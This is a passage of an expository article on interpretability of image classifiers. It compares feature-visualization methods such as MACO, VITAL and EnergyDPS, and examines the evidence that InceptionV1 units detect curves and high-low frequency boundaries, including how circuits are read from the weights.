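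| Fourier method | 673 | 259 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

MACO's category score more than doubles as the images become less realistic, so the most realistic images do not activate the unit most. Fixing the magnitudes reduces activation only slightly: without transformations, MACO scores 11.7 in the last column and the Fourier method scores 12.4. But MACO's FID without transformations is slightly worse than the Fourier method's, so much of the gain in realism seems to depend on the crops and noise, and not on the fixed magnitudes alone.

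MACO takes only an average spectrum from data, which can't add an arm to a dumbbell but can hide what a unit prefers. A unit that prefers fine stripes across the whole image would be most active if a few high-frequency waves were very strong, and MACO rules this out. Fel and his colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the natural spectrum. *Feature Accentuation* reports a related problem when the search starts from a real photograph and keeps that photograph's magnitudes fixed. The results were noisier and had less contrast than with ordinary Fourier coordinates, probably because the search had too little freedom.

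### VITAL: matching the features of photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of reference images instead of maximizing activation. It adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of 50 reference images. The references are random photographs from the category being visualized or, for an inner unit, patches of photographs that activate it strongly.

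The program compares distributions by sorting. Suppose a channel has activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 at four positions in the synthetic image, and the sorted activations of the references average 1.0, 0.2, 0 and 0. The program pairs the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on, so the four positions get targets of 1.0, 0, 0.2 and 0. The loss is the mean squared difference:

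(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.6² + 0.7²) / 4 ≈ 0.22

Most of the loss comes from the two extra strong responses. Ordinary activation maximization would favor these responses, which come from additional copies of the pattern, but this search removes them because photographs contain the pattern only once. Sorting the responses discards their positions, so the pattern can appear anywhere in the image.

Matching would also copy anything else the references share, such as the grass in the references for a unit for birds' beaks. For inner units, Görgün and her co-authors therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributed to the target unit's response. They leave out the scores by default for categories. When they tested adding them, the image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, kept little more than the cap and its colour. They describe the choice of whether to use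 the scores as a trade-off between what people find easy to interpret and what the model uses.

VITAL does much better than MACO on most of the published measures. ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the right category, against 29% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model trained on images with captions, recognized 67% of VITAL's images and 13% of MACO's. FID, where lower is better, fell from 361 to 59, but it compares feature statistics, which is close to what VITAL optimizes.

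The test on inner units is more informative because it measures whether the images activate their targets. For 90 units, Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. A score of 0.5 means that a synthetic image activates the unit more than one of these photographs does half the time. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. So images from the Fourier method and MACO, which are both designed to maximize activation, usually activated the unit less than these photographs did.

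VITAL takes more from data than MACO does. In its default version for categories, the objective does not include the target unit's score, and the category label only selects the references. The resulting image shows what photographs of the category have in common, expressed in the network's features. If most husky photographs contain snow, the image may contain snow even if snow does not affect the husky score. The method also loses local detail, which gave images of a Persian cat and a husky unrealistic structure.

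### EnergyDPS: a set of samples instead of one best image

The peak of a distribution can be quite unlike a typical sample from it. Take images in which each of 150,528 values is independent random noise around mid-grey. The single most probable image is plain grey, but a random draw practically never looks plain grey. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to activation maximization, and propose explaining a unit by a whole distribution of images q. Among all distributions with an average activation of at least m, they choose the one closest to natural images p:

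minimize KL(q‖p) subject to E_q[a(x)] ≥ m

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p. The solution has a simple form:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βa(x))

Each image's weight is its natural probability times a factor that grows with activation, at a rate set by β, which depends on m. For example, suppose 90% of images have an activation of 0, 9% have 1 and 1% have 2, and choose β so that each unit of activation multiplies the weight by 10. The three groups then have weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, so their new shares are 32%, 32% and 36%. Keeping only the images with an activation of at least 1 would give a similar average activation, but 90% of those images would be exactly at the cutoff.

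The EnergyDPS sampler approximates this distribution with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. It starts from noise, and at each step the diffusion model estimates the finished image. The sampler then adds the gradient of the activation, computed on that estimate, to the ordinary denoising step. This is close to the 2017 update rule, with a diffusion model as p(x).

Zhou and his co-authors tested the sampler on DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, using features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder rather than single units. For 100 random features, they brought all methods to similar activations, about 15 to 17, and scored the images with two automatic measures of quality. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on the first, against 0.42 for MACO, and 6.8 on the second, against 4.5. Human raters also found its images clearer. But the appendix describes the MACO baseline as optimizing pixels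 directly, whereas Fel's method optimizes phases, so the comparison may not be good evidence about MACO itself. On the one feature shown for *DEXTER*, it reached an activation of only 1.4, while other methods reached about 15. Zhou and his co-authors attribute this to the prompt, since many features have no short description in words.

EnergyDPS brings in an entire model of ImageNet photographs. In the dumbbell example, if photographs follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same correlation of 0.8, the average sample is β · (1, 0.8), which includes the arm. Zhou and his co-authors could defend including it, because they define an explanation as the way a feature changes the distribution of natural images. Such an explanation describes what photographs look like when the unit fires, as dataset examples also do, but not what makes it fire. They acknowledge that their prior may miss evidence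 that the network uses but that doesn't look natural.

### Vision transformers and robust networks

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers. The standard ViT-B/16 uses 768 numbers per patch and has 12 blocks. In each block, an attention layer computes three more lists per patch, called queries, keys and values, and uses them to mix information between patches. A feed-forward layer then expands each patch's list to 3,072 numbers and compresses it back to 768.

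Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, maximized individual entries of these lists, summed over all patches. Queries, keys and values gave high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and late blocks. The expanded feed-forward lists gave readable images that progressed from textures to parts to whole objects, as in convolutional networks. Their explanation is that 768 numbers have to represent so many concepts that each number mixes several, while the wider feed-forward layer can represent them separately.

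A later result fits this explanation. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) found the six units that contributed most to a classifier's decision about a photograph, used MACO to make one image that activated all six, and ran the classifier on that image. ResNet-50 assigned it to the original category 92% of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11% of the time. When they used six features from a sparse autoencoder instead of six raw units, the transformer's figure rose to 99%. Both tests used MACO, so the low figure was largely due to the choice of what to visualize. This can't be the only problem, because Fel and his colleagues found excess noise even when they maximized the transformer's category scores.

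The noise is also a poor guide to what transformers use in photographs. Ghiasi and colleagues found that transformers' predictions depend much less on high frequencies than those of convolutional networks. An image can also have recognizable details without showing a recognizable category. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (Gustav, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) used Fourier coordinates to make images for nine tissue types from a pathology transformer. Four pathologists could identify fat by its large empty droplets, but often confused muscle with connective tissue. Their agreement was 0.75 on real scans and 0.31 on the generated images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

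Adversarially robust networks give cleaner images for a different reason. Their training includes images altered to cause as much error as possible, so they learn to ignore small, scattered changes. In the earlier example, an invisible change of 0.01 in each of 150,528 values raised an activation by 1.5. To limit that rise to 0.1, the average gradient entry would have to shrink from 0.001 to about 0.00007. The network must still distinguish cats from dogs, so training cannot suppress its response to everything, and the remaining gradient mostly reflects large, visible differences. The cleaner image therefore comes from the network rather than from a prior. But a robust network has different weights from its ordinary counterpart, so its clean images may not show what the ordinary network detects.

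### Can a measure separate faithful images from natural-looking ones?

Neither activation nor realism alone can show how much of an image comes from the network. Noise scores very well on activation, and Fel and his colleagues left learned priors out of their comparison because such methods would inevitably get better scores on FID, a measure of realism. CLIP's recognition rate has the same weakness. On one large vision transformer, CLIP recognized 68% of VITAL's images but only 65% of real photographs, so the score rewards images for being typical of their category. Zhou and his co-authors also replaced their ImageNet prior with a diffusion model trained only on faces. Its images for 100 random features still beat their MACO baseline on both quality measures, although there is little reason to expect a face model to depict such features well.

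Comparing realism at equal activation, as they did, is better, but it fails in the dumbbell example. The images (1, 0) and (1, 0.8) activate the unit equally, but the comparison favors the second because the irrelevant arm makes it look more natural. Testing whether other classifiers recognize the image has the opposite fault, because it penalizes some faithful images. If one network has learned a shortcut that others lack, the others should do badly at recognizing an accurate picture of it.

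Gustav and colleagues tested whether automatic measures could replace the pathologists, using images made to reproduce typical internal activations of their network. One measure, distance from real tissue in feature space, agreed with the pathologists hardly better than chance. Labels based on how much the activations contributed to each category did much better when the categories were distinct, matching the pathologists about as well as the pathologists matched each other. No measure fully replaced them, and the pathologists' agreement showed only how recognizable the images were, not what the network uses.

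Intervening on the image is more direct. Erasing the arm and measuring the activation again would show that the unit ignores it. One could also repeat the search with different priors, generate images that reach the same activation, and keep only the content they all share. The experiment with the faces-only model changed the prior but scored the quality of the images instead of comparing their content. A third test is to check whether a synthetic image activates the unit through the same earlier units as photographs do, though VITAL's images have an advantage on this test because the method matches activations in earlier layers.

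## What would show that a neuron really detects curves?

A synthesized image is only one kind of evidence about what a unit detects. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve detectors in mixed3b really detect curves, four based on the units' responses to images and three on the weights. The table shows which of four claims each argument can support: that curves make the unit fire (cause), that many kinds of curve make it fire (range), that nothing else makes it fire (exclusivity), and that later layers use it as a curve detector (use).

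| Argument | Evidence | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images synthesized to activate the unit reliably contain curves | Cause |
| Dataset examples | ImageNet photographs that strongly activate the unit reliably contain curves at the expected orientation | Exclusivity, for images like those in ImageNet |
| Synthetic examples | The unit fires for drawn curves near its orientation, but not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners | Cause and range; exclusivity only against the other shapes drawn |
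| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one unit gradually stops firing and the next one starts | Cause and range |
| Feature implementation | The weights leading into the unit amount to a method for detecting curves | Cause; exclusivity in part, because many small weights remain unexplained |
| Feature use | Later units that respond to circles or spirals take input from the unit | Use |
| Handwritten circuits | Units with weights set by hand respond much like the originals | Cause and range, by confirming the reading of the weights |

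Only one of the seven arguments directly concerns how the network uses the neuron, and none shows that the neuron would respond only to curves in every possible image. For the last argument, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hand-built neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

Dataset examples, drawn stimuli and tuning curves are classic methods in visual neuroscience, and Olah and his co-authors write that their arguments seem to meet that field's standards of evidence. But those standards aren't very settled. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), Pohl, Walker and colleagues note that neuroscientists report high uncertainty about which findings count as evidence that a brain response represents something. They propose four dimensions that resemble the four claims about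 a unit. A response can carry information about a feature (sensitivity), vary little for other reasons (specificity), stay the same when other features change (invariance), and be used by the rest of the brain (functionality).

Pohl and colleagues also warn that the result depends on which other features an experiment includes. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red and the unripe ones green, a brain response to redness will look like a response to ripeness. A supposed curve detector could be responding to clocks, or to any shape with the right orientation. An experiment can only rule out the alternatives it varies separately from curves.

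### Does a synthesized image establish a cause?

Activation maximization produced curves every time the researchers applied it to these units, even with a diversity term. Olah and his co-authors say this establishes a causal link, because the search starts from random noise and everything it adds to the image is there to make the unit fire more. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument about another family of units.

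The image completely determines the activation, so if a unit fires strongly on a synthesized image, that image as a whole is sufficient to make it fire. It is less certain that the curve in the image is what makes the unit fire. Without a regularizer, the search for such an image returns noise that also activates the unit strongly, and that noise is sufficient in the same sense. Curves appear only once the researcher adds constraints. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues object that these constraints may affect how faithfully the image shows what causes the activation. The claim that every pixel contributes to the activation also seems too strong, since Schubert and colleagues think that some patterns in their own images probably lie outside the area that influences the neuron.

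I think the most defensible causal claim is that some images containing curves make the unit fire, and that a search with no built-in preference for curves keeps finding such images. The 2017 regularizers favour smooth images and natural colours, but they don't favour arcs at one orientation over another. So when ten units yield arcs at ten different orientations, the difference must come from the units.

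The images can also reveal causes of a neuron's firing that the label "curves" leaves out. Images for curve detectors contain short lines at right angles to the curve, and the units respond slightly more when such lines are present. The researchers call this combing. They found it in many networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, but they have no settled explanation. It may arise because many curves in the modern world have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. It could also be a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors out of simpler units.

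A synthesized image gives much less information about weaker causes. As Zimmermann and his co-authors point out, describing a function completely generally takes more than knowing its extremes. Suppose a unit's activation is

a = max(3c, t)

where c is the amount of curve in an image and t is the amount of some texture, each between 0 and 1. The best image contains a full curve and has an activation of 3. The texture alone gives an activation of 1, so the unit does fire for it, but someone who looks only at the best image will never find out. The diversity term may not help either. Replacing one of two curve images with a texture image reduces the total activation from 6 to 4, and the program will do this only if it gains more than 2 from the added diversity.

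Dataset examples from the whole range of activations can reveal a weak cause if it is common, but both methods can miss a cause that is weak and rare. Olah and his co-authors leave roughly this gap open when they write that their arguments don't fully exclude a rare secondary stimulus.

The causal claim also raises the practical question of whether the images help people predict what an intervention will do. When Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, synthesized images did not help substantially more than ordinary dataset examples.

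### Unit 3b:379 on photographs

In 2020, Distill published the most thorough study of the curve detectors, by Nick Cammarata and five co-authors. Mixed3b has ten of these units, and the researchers did the experiments that needed a lot of manual work mainly on channel 379, which they call 3b:379.

The investigation began with how often the neuron fires. Its input to the ReLU averages about −200 across the dataset, so it is usually far from firing. It fires in about 11% of cases, and higher activations are exponentially rarer.

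A further test was to sample images at random from different parts of the unit's activation range. The images with the highest activations contained curves similar to the unit's synthesized image. Those with weakly positive activations contained curves that were too flat, slightly misoriented, or otherwise flawed. Activations near zero mostly came from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off, and the most negative came from curves that were further off. The response therefore declines gradually as the curve gets worse, and no second kind of stimulus appeared at moderate activations.

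Many of the images that activate 3b:379 most strongly are photographs of clocks. To check that the unit was responding to the curves and not to the clocks, the researchers used attribution, which measured how much each unit in the previous layer, mixed3a, contributed to 3b:379's total on a given photograph. They treated that total as a weighted sum, so each contribution was the earlier unit's activation times its weight. They then synthesized an image to activate the earlier units in proportion to their contributions, including the negative ones. The resulting images showed curves, which the researchers took as evidence that curves in the photographs were responsible for the unit's response.

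Cammarata also labeled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations. He sampled a fixed number from each band of activations, so that strong responses were well represented even though they are rare. He used four labels:

- Curve: a curve across most of the image, at an orientation similar to the one in the unit's synthesized image.
- Imperfect curve: a similar curve with a significant defect, such as being too flat or having an angle in the middle.
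- Opposing curve: a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.
- Unrelated: no curve.

The labels matched the activations of unit 3b:379 well, and nearly all the images that activated it strongly showed curves. But strong activations are a tiny fraction of all cases, and when the unit fires, it usually fires weakly. Whether it counts as a curve detector therefore depends on how much weight we give the weak responses.

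Counting every case equally makes the unit look like a poor detector, because a small rate of labeling errors among the weak and silent cases can outnumber all the strong responses. If activations follow an exponential distribution, those more than five times the average make up 0.7% of the cases in which the unit fires, or about 0.07% of all cases. Suppose Cammarata mistakenly labeled as curves 1 in 100 of the images that leave the unit silent. Those errors would make up about 0.9% of all cases, more than twelve times as many as the strong responses. The researchers decided against reporting what share of all curves the unit detects, because labeling errors could dominate the figure.

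They instead weighted each case by its activation. For a label L, this gives

share of L = Σ a · p(a) · q_L(a) / Σ a · p(a)

where the sum runs over bands of activation, p(a) is how often activations in the band occur, and q_L(a) is the fraction of images in the band with label L. The idea is that a strong activation influences later layers more than a weak one. With an exponential distribution, activations more than three times the average are only 5% of the cases in which the unit fires, but they contribute 20% of the total activation.

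By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's expected activation. The researchers consider this figure conservative and attribute the rest to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. But 45% is a lot to explain this way, and a weak response to many miscellaneous things would produce the same number.

The researchers have some evidence of labeling errors. When they applied the attribution method to images that Cammarata had not labeled as curves, many turned out to contain subtle ones. He had begun to see afterimages after looking at so many curves, and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was there. The researchers conclude that in these cases the unit detects curves better than a person does. This may well be true of some images, but the attribution method can't establish it alone. It shows which earlier units contributed, many of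 which detect lines and small curves. If noise in a photograph activated those units, the method would still draw a curve.

Another weakness is that one person did all the labeling. Cammarata knew the hypothesis, and his definition of a curve referred to the unit's synthesized image. Hiding the activations kept him from favoring images he knew had activated the unit, but someone else might have drawn the boundary between "imperfect curve" and "unrelated" in a different place. A second labeler would have made it possible to measure agreement. Researchers have since automated much of this work. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write descriptions of units in language models, and the tests of those descriptions include simulating the unit's activations and synthesizing new inputs.

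### Drawn curves

Photographs with clear curves are uncommon, and they don't come with measurements of orientation or radius. Cammarata and his co-authors therefore drew their own curves, as neuroscientists had done to study curve-detecting cells in brains. They varied the orientation and curvature and recorded the neuron's activation for each combination. The drawings that most strongly activated the neuron resembled the curve in its synthesized image, and they raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset.

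The response to a simple drawing of an arc is better evidence of cause than the synthesized image, because the drawing contains no clock face or wheel that could be responsible. The experiment also supports the claim about range. The unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii, to curves in various colours, and to filled shapes as well as outlines. Tighter curves activated it over a wider range of orientations, as expected, because a tight curve turns through more directions within the same frame, up to a full circle, which contains curves at every orientation.

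But even among the curves that activated the unit, changes in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see moved the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers call the curve detectors fragile, and report the same problem in edge detectors as early as the network's second layer. They varied only two properties of a simple drawing, and expect a search over all the pixels to find much worse cases.

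This sensitivity to tiny changes in a drawing limits claims about both range and exclusivity. A curve of the right orientation and radius usually activates the unit, but it is hard to predict exactly how strongly from those two numbers. There are also very probably images with no visible curve that activate the unit strongly, so a claim of exclusivity is plausible only for images that resemble photographs or simple drawings.

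Curve detectors also respond somewhat to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. One explanation is that a straight edge is the limiting case of a curve, with an infinite radius. Another is that the detectors respond to anything with the right orientation. To distinguish the two, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. A detector responded when either line matched a tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did, which is when the angle looked most like that curve. The researchers then rounded off the corner in steps. Each rounder version reached a higher peak activation than the one before, so the detectors respond to curvature and not only to orientation.

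Strictly speaking, the neurons don't detect curves exclusively, because they also respond weakly to edges and angles. Cammarata and his co-authors see these responses as a natural result of how the network detects curves, not as a second function. This seems reasonable to me, since the network builds the detectors partly from units that respond to lines. But under this interpretation, a "pure" curve detector can respond to anything sufficiently similar to a curve, and similarity is partly a matter of judgment.

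Unit 4a:406, in the next layer (mixed4a), shows how testing with drawings alone can mislead. It responds to drawn curves that face upward, but also to curves at two other angles, so it looks like a curve detector with a confusing second function. Dataset examples suggested a simpler explanation, that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The researchers think it is better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions, and they cite it as an example of how subjective such labels can be.

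### Ten orientations

A tuning curve is a graph of a unit's response as one property of the stimulus changes. The researchers made tuning curves for orientation by rotating photographs that activated one of the curve detectors and recording the activations of all ten units. Each unit's curve had a single bump around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response declined, the next unit's rose.

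Rotating a photograph changes the orientation of the curve but leaves the colours, textures and objects the same, so it is a controlled test of whether orientation matters, using real photographs instead of drawings. If 3b:379 were simply a clock detector, rotating a clock should make little difference to its response, and there would be no reason for another unit to respond in its place at a particular angle.

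The joint tuning test could have given a messier result than a single bump. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) measured how units in convolutional networks responded to rotated pictures of a staple, a shoe, a car and a banana. Most of the units' tuning curves had several peaks, whereas those of cells in the monkey brain typically had one. This experiment is not directly comparable to the joint tuning test, because the curve detectors in that test saw images chosen to activate them.

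The claim that the ten units together cover all orientations needs some qualification, because the units are not evenly spaced at 36 degrees and their tuning curves leave two large gaps and some smaller ones. Cammarata and his co-authors point out that the layer also has "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two different orientations and help fill the gaps. Gorton later used a sparse autoencoder to find additional curve detectors in the gaps.

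*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, suggests why the spacing is uneven. The team trained a small network to describe InceptionV1's activations using blocks of several directions each. A single block responded to curves at every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the layer's activations traced a closed loop. Such a loop can be written as a sum of waves that repeat once per turn, twice per turn, and so on. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

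The wave that repeats twice has the same value for curves that face opposite ways. This would explain why some families of curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond the same way to a curve and to that curve rotated by 180 degrees. It may also explain the weak responses to curves at the opposite orientation, which Cammarata and his co-authors call echoes in the 2020 study. Echoes occur in the curve detectors of the two layers before mixed3b but not in those of mixed3b.

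If this analysis is right, each of the ten units measures part of one continuous representation of orientation, and there is no particular reason for them to be evenly spaced. The behavioural evidence about 3b:379 would still hold, since curves near its preferred orientation do make it fire. But a list of ten detectors would be a rather coarse description of how the layer represents curves.

### A feature that nobody expected

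Neuroscientists had found curve-detecting cells in brains long before the Circuits program, so researchers might have seen curves in the images because they expected to. High-low frequency detectors are harder to explain by expectation. While going through the early layers of InceptionV1, the researchers found fifteen units in mixed3a whose synthesized images had a fine, detailed pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other. Schubert and colleagues write that they would not have expected such a feature.

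Researchers used the same methods to test whether some units detect a contrast between fine and smooth areas. With a diversity term, the images varied in other ways but kept this contrast. The photographs that most activated one of the units often showed a detailed object in focus against a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. The unit also fired at the text of a watermark and at the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen. All these photographs contain a change in the level of detail, which explains the unit's responses better than the boundaries of objects do.

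For the tuning curves, Schubert and his co-authors drew images with a fine wave pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They varied the orientation of the pattern and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered the full circle. The researchers also found similar units about 30% of the way through three other image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50.

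The drawings were an independent test in one respect, because the description could have failed if the units had been responding to some detail of the synthesized images other than the change in frequency. But the researchers designed the drawings around that description, so the test was not well suited to finding completely different kinds of response. The same is true of the drawn curves.

Knowing what makes these units fire also doesn't tell us what the network uses them for. Later units mostly use them to help detect object boundaries, often without distinguishing which side has the finer detail. A description of their use would therefore mention boundaries, even though the units sometimes fire where there is no boundary.

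In *Zoom In*, Olah and his co-authors also proposed that similar features form in different networks, a claim they call universality. They wrote that the evidence for this claim would be extremely strong if researchers used artificial networks to predict an unknown feature and then found it in brains. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) reports cells that look quite similar to these detectors. Such a cell responds best to a fine texture in one part of its receptive field, where the texture's exact position matters little, and to a fixed, coarse pattern in another part.

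### How typical are the curve detectors?

Cammarata and his co-authors expected to understand the curve detectors in a week but spent months on them. They also report that they had understood the basics at first glance, from the synthesized images and dataset examples. A quick look might not be enough for other units, though, because the team chose curve detectors partly for being easy to study. Curves are simple to draw, and the units are only a few layers away from the pixels.

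The same tests take much more work for units in later layers. *Zoom In* describes a unit that seems to detect dog heads in any pose. Its synthesized image has recognizable parts but an impossible geometry. The dataset examples support the label. To repeat the test with drawings, researchers would need a three-dimensional model of a dog's head to render from different angles. Olah and his co-authors suggest relying more on the weights for such units, since examining them doesn't require new stimuli.

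Most units have been studied far less than 3b:379. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 units of the first five layers into families, but acknowledges that many units were inspected for only a few minutes and that some families are just categories of convenience. It compares a synthesized image to a variable name in a program, because the image is easier to remember than a number but isn't meant to capture everything the unit does.

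## How are algorithms read from the weights between neurons?

Variable names are useful because they make the rest of a program readable. In an image classifier, the units correspond to the variables and the weights between them to the instructions. Olah and colleagues based the Circuits program on three claims about what a reader of the weights will find:

- Features: networks consist of features, such as curves or floppy ears, that researchers can rigorously study and understand. A feature corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in one layer and often just a single unit.
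- Circuits: weights connect these features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
- Universality: similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

"Zoom In" calls its claims speculative and states them strongly on purpose. It follows the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form in much the same way as crystals, was badly wrong. If universality were false, a circuit would still explain the network it was found in. The claim about circuits would be harder to sustain if the claim about features were false, because nobody can interpret a weight without knowing which features it connects.

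### What a weight means

A weight is the same for every image, so it can be read without sample inputs, but interpreting it requires knowing what the neurons at both ends detect. For example, if the earlier neuron detects short arcs and the later one detects longer curves, a weight of 0.7 between them means that a short arc counts as evidence for a longer curve. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where someone has to work out what each stored value represents before the instructions make sense. The paper usually labels both ends of a weight with feature visualizations.

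If either of two connected neurons is misnamed, the algorithm read from the weight between them will be wrong. Researchers often check the names against dataset examples, so a reading of the weights may still depend indirectly on sample images.

A unit's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so each input's attribution on a given image is its weight times its activation. The attributions and the constant add up exactly to the unit's value before the ReLU.

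Suppose a curve detector has a constant of zero and three inputs: a simpler detector for the same curve (weight +1), a line detector (+1), and a simpler detector for the opposite curve (−1).

| Image | Activations of the three inputs | Attributions | Total | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | 2, 1, 0 | +2, +1, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Straight line | 0, 1, 0 | 0, +1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite curve | 0, 1, 2 | 0, +1, −2 | −1 | 0 |

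On the matching curve, the third input has an attribution of zero, so someone who studied only that image would not learn that opposite curves inhibit the unit. The weight of −1 shows this without any image. But the weights don't show how often each input fires. If the opposite-curve detector never fired on real photographs, its weight would have no effect in practice.

### From short curves to longer ones

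The curve detectors in mixed3b take most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. A 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects each of these simpler curve detectors to each curve detector in mixed3b. When the two detectors respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative.

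An example with made-up weights shows what this grid computes. Five positions along an arc have weights of 1, and the other twenty have weights of −0.1. When a photograph contains a matching arc, the early detector fires at all five positions, and with activations of 1 the total is 5. If the early detector instead fires at five positions off the arc, the total is −0.5, which does not excite the later unit. So the later unit responds when short curves lie along a longer one and each is roughly tangent to it.

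The early detector for the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same arc. These weights help distinguish an arch from a bowl, which a line detector can't do at their midpoints because both run horizontally there. The inhibition may also explain why the curve detectors in mixed3b don't respond to opposite curves, although the early ones respond weakly.

Early detectors with a slightly different orientation also excite the later unit, but their weights are larger on the side of the curve that they fit better. Several early detectors can therefore together detect a bend. When the later unit's preferred orientation rotates, the pattern of weights rotates with it. Olah and his co-authors call this an equivariant circuit. Because of this symmetry, someone who understands one of the ten curve detectors largely understands the other nine.

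### Dog heads facing left and right

A larger circuit in InceptionV1 detects dog heads and spans four layers. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so the network has many units that detect parts of dogs. Over three layers, one pathway detects heads facing left and a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right. At each step the two pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Units in the final layer take positive input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way.

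Each step depends on position. Units that detect a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side of the neck. In the final step, left-facing and right-facing heads excite the pose-invariant unit over areas that extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout is in the same place for both.

Olah and his co-authors call the pattern "unioning over cases". They were somewhat surprised that training produced it, because the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also found more direct connections from parts of heads to the final units, so the two pathways don't fully explain how those units respond.

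A simplified version shows the logic. Let L and R be the evidence in one patch for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

left unit = max(0, L − R)
right unit = max(0, R − L)
pose-invariant unit = left unit + right unit

The pose-invariant unit has an activation of 1 if only one kind of evidence is present, with a value of 1, and 0 if both are present equally. The circuit therefore behaves a little like the logical operation XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

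### Combining weights across several layers

Sometimes the two units of interest are not in adjacent layers. Suppose unit x feeds unit h with a weight of 2, and h feeds unit y with a weight of 3. As long as h is on, raising x by 1 raises y's total by 6. If there are several units in between, the products along all the routes add up. For whole layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, this gives the expanded weights

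E = W₂W₁

Voss and colleagues compute them by taking gradients through the network after replacing each nonlinear step with the closest linear one.

Even the 5-by-5 grids of the curve circuit are expanded weights. InceptionV1 first compresses a layer's channels into a much smaller set, called a bottleneck, and then applies the 5-by-5 filter to that set. Bottleneck units are often hard to name because they compress so much information, so the researchers multiply the weights of the two steps together and connect the wider layers directly. This skips the ReLU between the two steps, so the expanded weight shows a connection through a bottleneck unit even when that unit is off and the real network passes nothing through it.

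Expanding weights can make a circuit clearer. Unit 208 in mixed3b detects black-and-white centres, and its strongest inputs are five units that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights to the layer before those units show that the five units together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

But expanding weights can also hide a circuit completely. In the simplified dog circuit, L excites the left unit with a weight of +1 and inhibits the right unit with a weight of −1. The pose-invariant unit adds the two units' outputs, so the expanded weight from L is 1 − 1 = 0. The expanded weight from R is also 0. The pose-invariant unit responds only to the two kinds of head, but its expanded weights are the same as if it ignored both.

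Voss and her co-authors found a real case of this cancellation in the boundary detectors of mixed3b, which fire at a change in the level of detail regardless of which side is finer. Fine texture excites some of the detectors' inputs and inhibits others, and the two influences cancel in the expanded weights. One remedy is to find the largest gradient that any input could produce between the two units. Another is to compute the gradient on actual images, but then the result depends on which images are used.

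Researchers can also simplify a set of weights by grouping units that act together. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates many columns of weights as combinations of a few shared patterns. For six of the detectors, two patterns explained most of the structure. One combined earlier units that respond to fine texture, and the other combined those that respond to coarse texture. Each detector has positive weights from the fine pattern on one side and negative weights from it on the other, and the reverse for the coarse pattern.

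To check these names, the researchers drew textures with a single frequency. One pattern responded to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, and rotating the texture made little difference. The finely textured side of the synthesized images oddly contains only greens and magentas. A possible explanation from the weights is that the fine pattern responds slightly to those colours.

A unit's name isn't enough to predict its role. Unit 181 in the layer conv2d2 seems to detect a contrast between textures, but its weights to a high-low frequency detector match those of the units for fine texture. If the detector used 181 to find a contrast between textures, these weights should form a positive stripe down the middle, where the two textures meet. The detector apparently uses 181 as evidence of fine detail, and the researchers suggest that 181 may respond more strongly to high frequencies.

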